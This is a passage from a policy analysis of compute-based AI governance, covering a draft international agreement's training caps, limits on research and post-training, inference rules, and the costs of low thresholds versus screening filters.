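| 10²² | Report the run, get approval and accept monitoring | 1 week |
| 10²³ | No post-training | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ | No training | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues set the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 3 × 10²⁴. At 3-fold progress a year, a new model at the cap would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and at 16-fold after five months. They don't consider these models dangerous, so a model at the cap would take longer to become dangerous, but nobody knows how much longer. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

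The post-training limit exists because a cap on new training runs doesn't cover models that have already been trained. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running published models, but they can try to stop anyone from modifying them with large amounts of compute.

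A limit of 10²³ FLOP still allows some large gains. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero probably took less than that, so a developer could repeat it without crossing the limit. The draft's main protection against such a run is the approval process above 10²² FLOP. The developer would have to hand over its training code and data, get written approval from both United States and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques on an approved list. The limit's strength also depends on whether several smaller runs on the same model count as one.

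The monitoring limit of 10²² is high enough that hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. It also lets the authorities see progress under the cap. A technical body could test models in the monitored band to see how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can now be. Scher and colleagues want that body to track elicitation as well, in case a new prompting method makes an old model much better at something dangerous.

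If the tests show that the limits are too high, the head of the technical body can change them immediately where waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council consents. The council at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Thirty days is fast enough to keep up with steady progress, since even at the 60-fold yearly rate the compute needed falls only by about 30% in that time. Disagreement is the larger risk, because one veto would restore the old limit. A lower limit also would not affect models that developers had already trained legally under the higher one.

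### Limits on research that lowers the compute needed

The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would cover training spread over many small sites and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues defend this mainly by citing the drift described in the previous section, which would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. They also worry about sudden advances, such as a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because these may come with little warning. Approaches other than deep learning, the technique behind current models, might need far less compute from the start.

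Barnett finds that many past innovations needed little compute, which would make a research ban hard to enforce. At the speed assumed in the table above, the 16 chips that anyone may own without monitoring could repeat the experiments behind the original Transformer in about 45 minutes.

The draft relies on watching people instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and propose interviews, monitoring of where former AI researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that such rules would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

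Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They compare it with American law on nuclear secrets, which makes some information secret from the moment anyone creates it. Courts have never settled whether that rule violates free speech when it applies to private researchers. It would also be hard to decide which AI research to restrict, because a better way to train a medical model may also improve a general one.

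The draft agreement's rules are unclear about scaffolds and prompts, which strongly affect how far the danger distribution shifts. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, but its commentary says the research ban should cover better algorithms for inference. If scaffolding research stayed legal, existing models would keep improving under the agreement, but banning it would affect many people who write ordinary software around a model.

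### Rules on running models

A developer can also add inference compute after a model has passed its tests. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. It took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the European Union's line of 10²⁵, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The poster proposes three rules for the EU's code of practice and for national safety institutes:

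- A provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model, and back this with signed technical specifications and logs.
- Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget as well as at ordinary settings.
- Providers would keep the model's full written reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request.

Testing at the maximum budget is the most useful of these for estimating danger-onset compute, because it would show how a single model's capability grows with inference compute. The declaration has a gap, since a limit on each call doesn't limit the number of calls. A user could still sample a thousand answers or run an agent for a month. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents can make hundreds of calls for one task, and warns that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. That is true of all users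 combined, but one agent on one task won't come close, because at the assessor's budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, matching R1's training compute would take 3.5 million attempts.

Caparelli Piochi notes three limits to the proposals. They work when a provider runs the model on its own servers, but for published weights they amount only to a note in the model's documentation. They don't cover distillation. And a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

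Ansari examined whether rules of this kind could work by rating 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of models. He found that the underlying technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use, but those 15 aren't necessarily ready for regulators, because the ratings assume a company that cooperates and users with low to medium skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform around it may survive.

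The ratings cover major commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging models on private hardware. They also depend on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

*The Closing Window* argues that rules on inference become essential once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone, because ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling inference afterwards would require them to find and monitor even small clusters. He also counts a model as dangerous if people could modify it to become so, which means a government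 would have to judge each model by what post-training could make of it.

Inference would be hard to control even under the MIRI researchers' own rules, which leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, just enough to hold the largest open models, whose weights Barnett puts at around 1,000 gigabytes. He suggests that inference scaling might be easier to control if dangerous results took so much compute that only large, monitored clusters could supply it. But 16 H100s at half their peak speed could perform 10²² FLOP in a week, 10,000 times the compute the assessor allowed for one attempt. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, so it would take longer in practice, but someone who wanted only a few answers could wait.

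### The costs of a low cap and the case for a filter

Each tenfold cut in the cap reduces the risk by less than the one before. On the assessor's curve, lowering the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP cuts the probability that the onset lies below it from 25% to 9%, and lowering it to 10²³ cuts the probability to 2%. A lower cap is also easier to evade. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s would need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but only ten weeks for 10²³. To keep the lower cap enforceable, governments would have to track smaller clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

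Scher and colleagues also list drawbacks of their proposal. The world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the risk of unchecked development is worse, including the risk that a handful of people would control a superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. So the main loss would be future improvements in general-purpose models. The size of that loss depends on how useful those models would have been, which is as uncertain as how dangerous they would have been.

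These drawbacks are much smaller if a threshold only selects models for closer inspection. Ansari considers training-compute thresholds necessary as a first screen but not sufficient to govern AI. A filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed DeepSeek-R1, but regulators could lower the threshold without banning anything. They could also test a sample of the models below it, with high inference budgets and good scaffolds, to find out what the filter misses.

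The work of testing models limits how low regulators can set the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos warned that covering models trained with as little as 10²³ FLOP would mean monitoring hundreds of them. Regulators could reduce this work by fully testing one representative of each model family and checking the rest more briefly, but they might then miss a specialised model. A developer can fine-tune a small model for one dangerous task with very little compute, so a compute threshold will probably miss such models wherever regulators set it.
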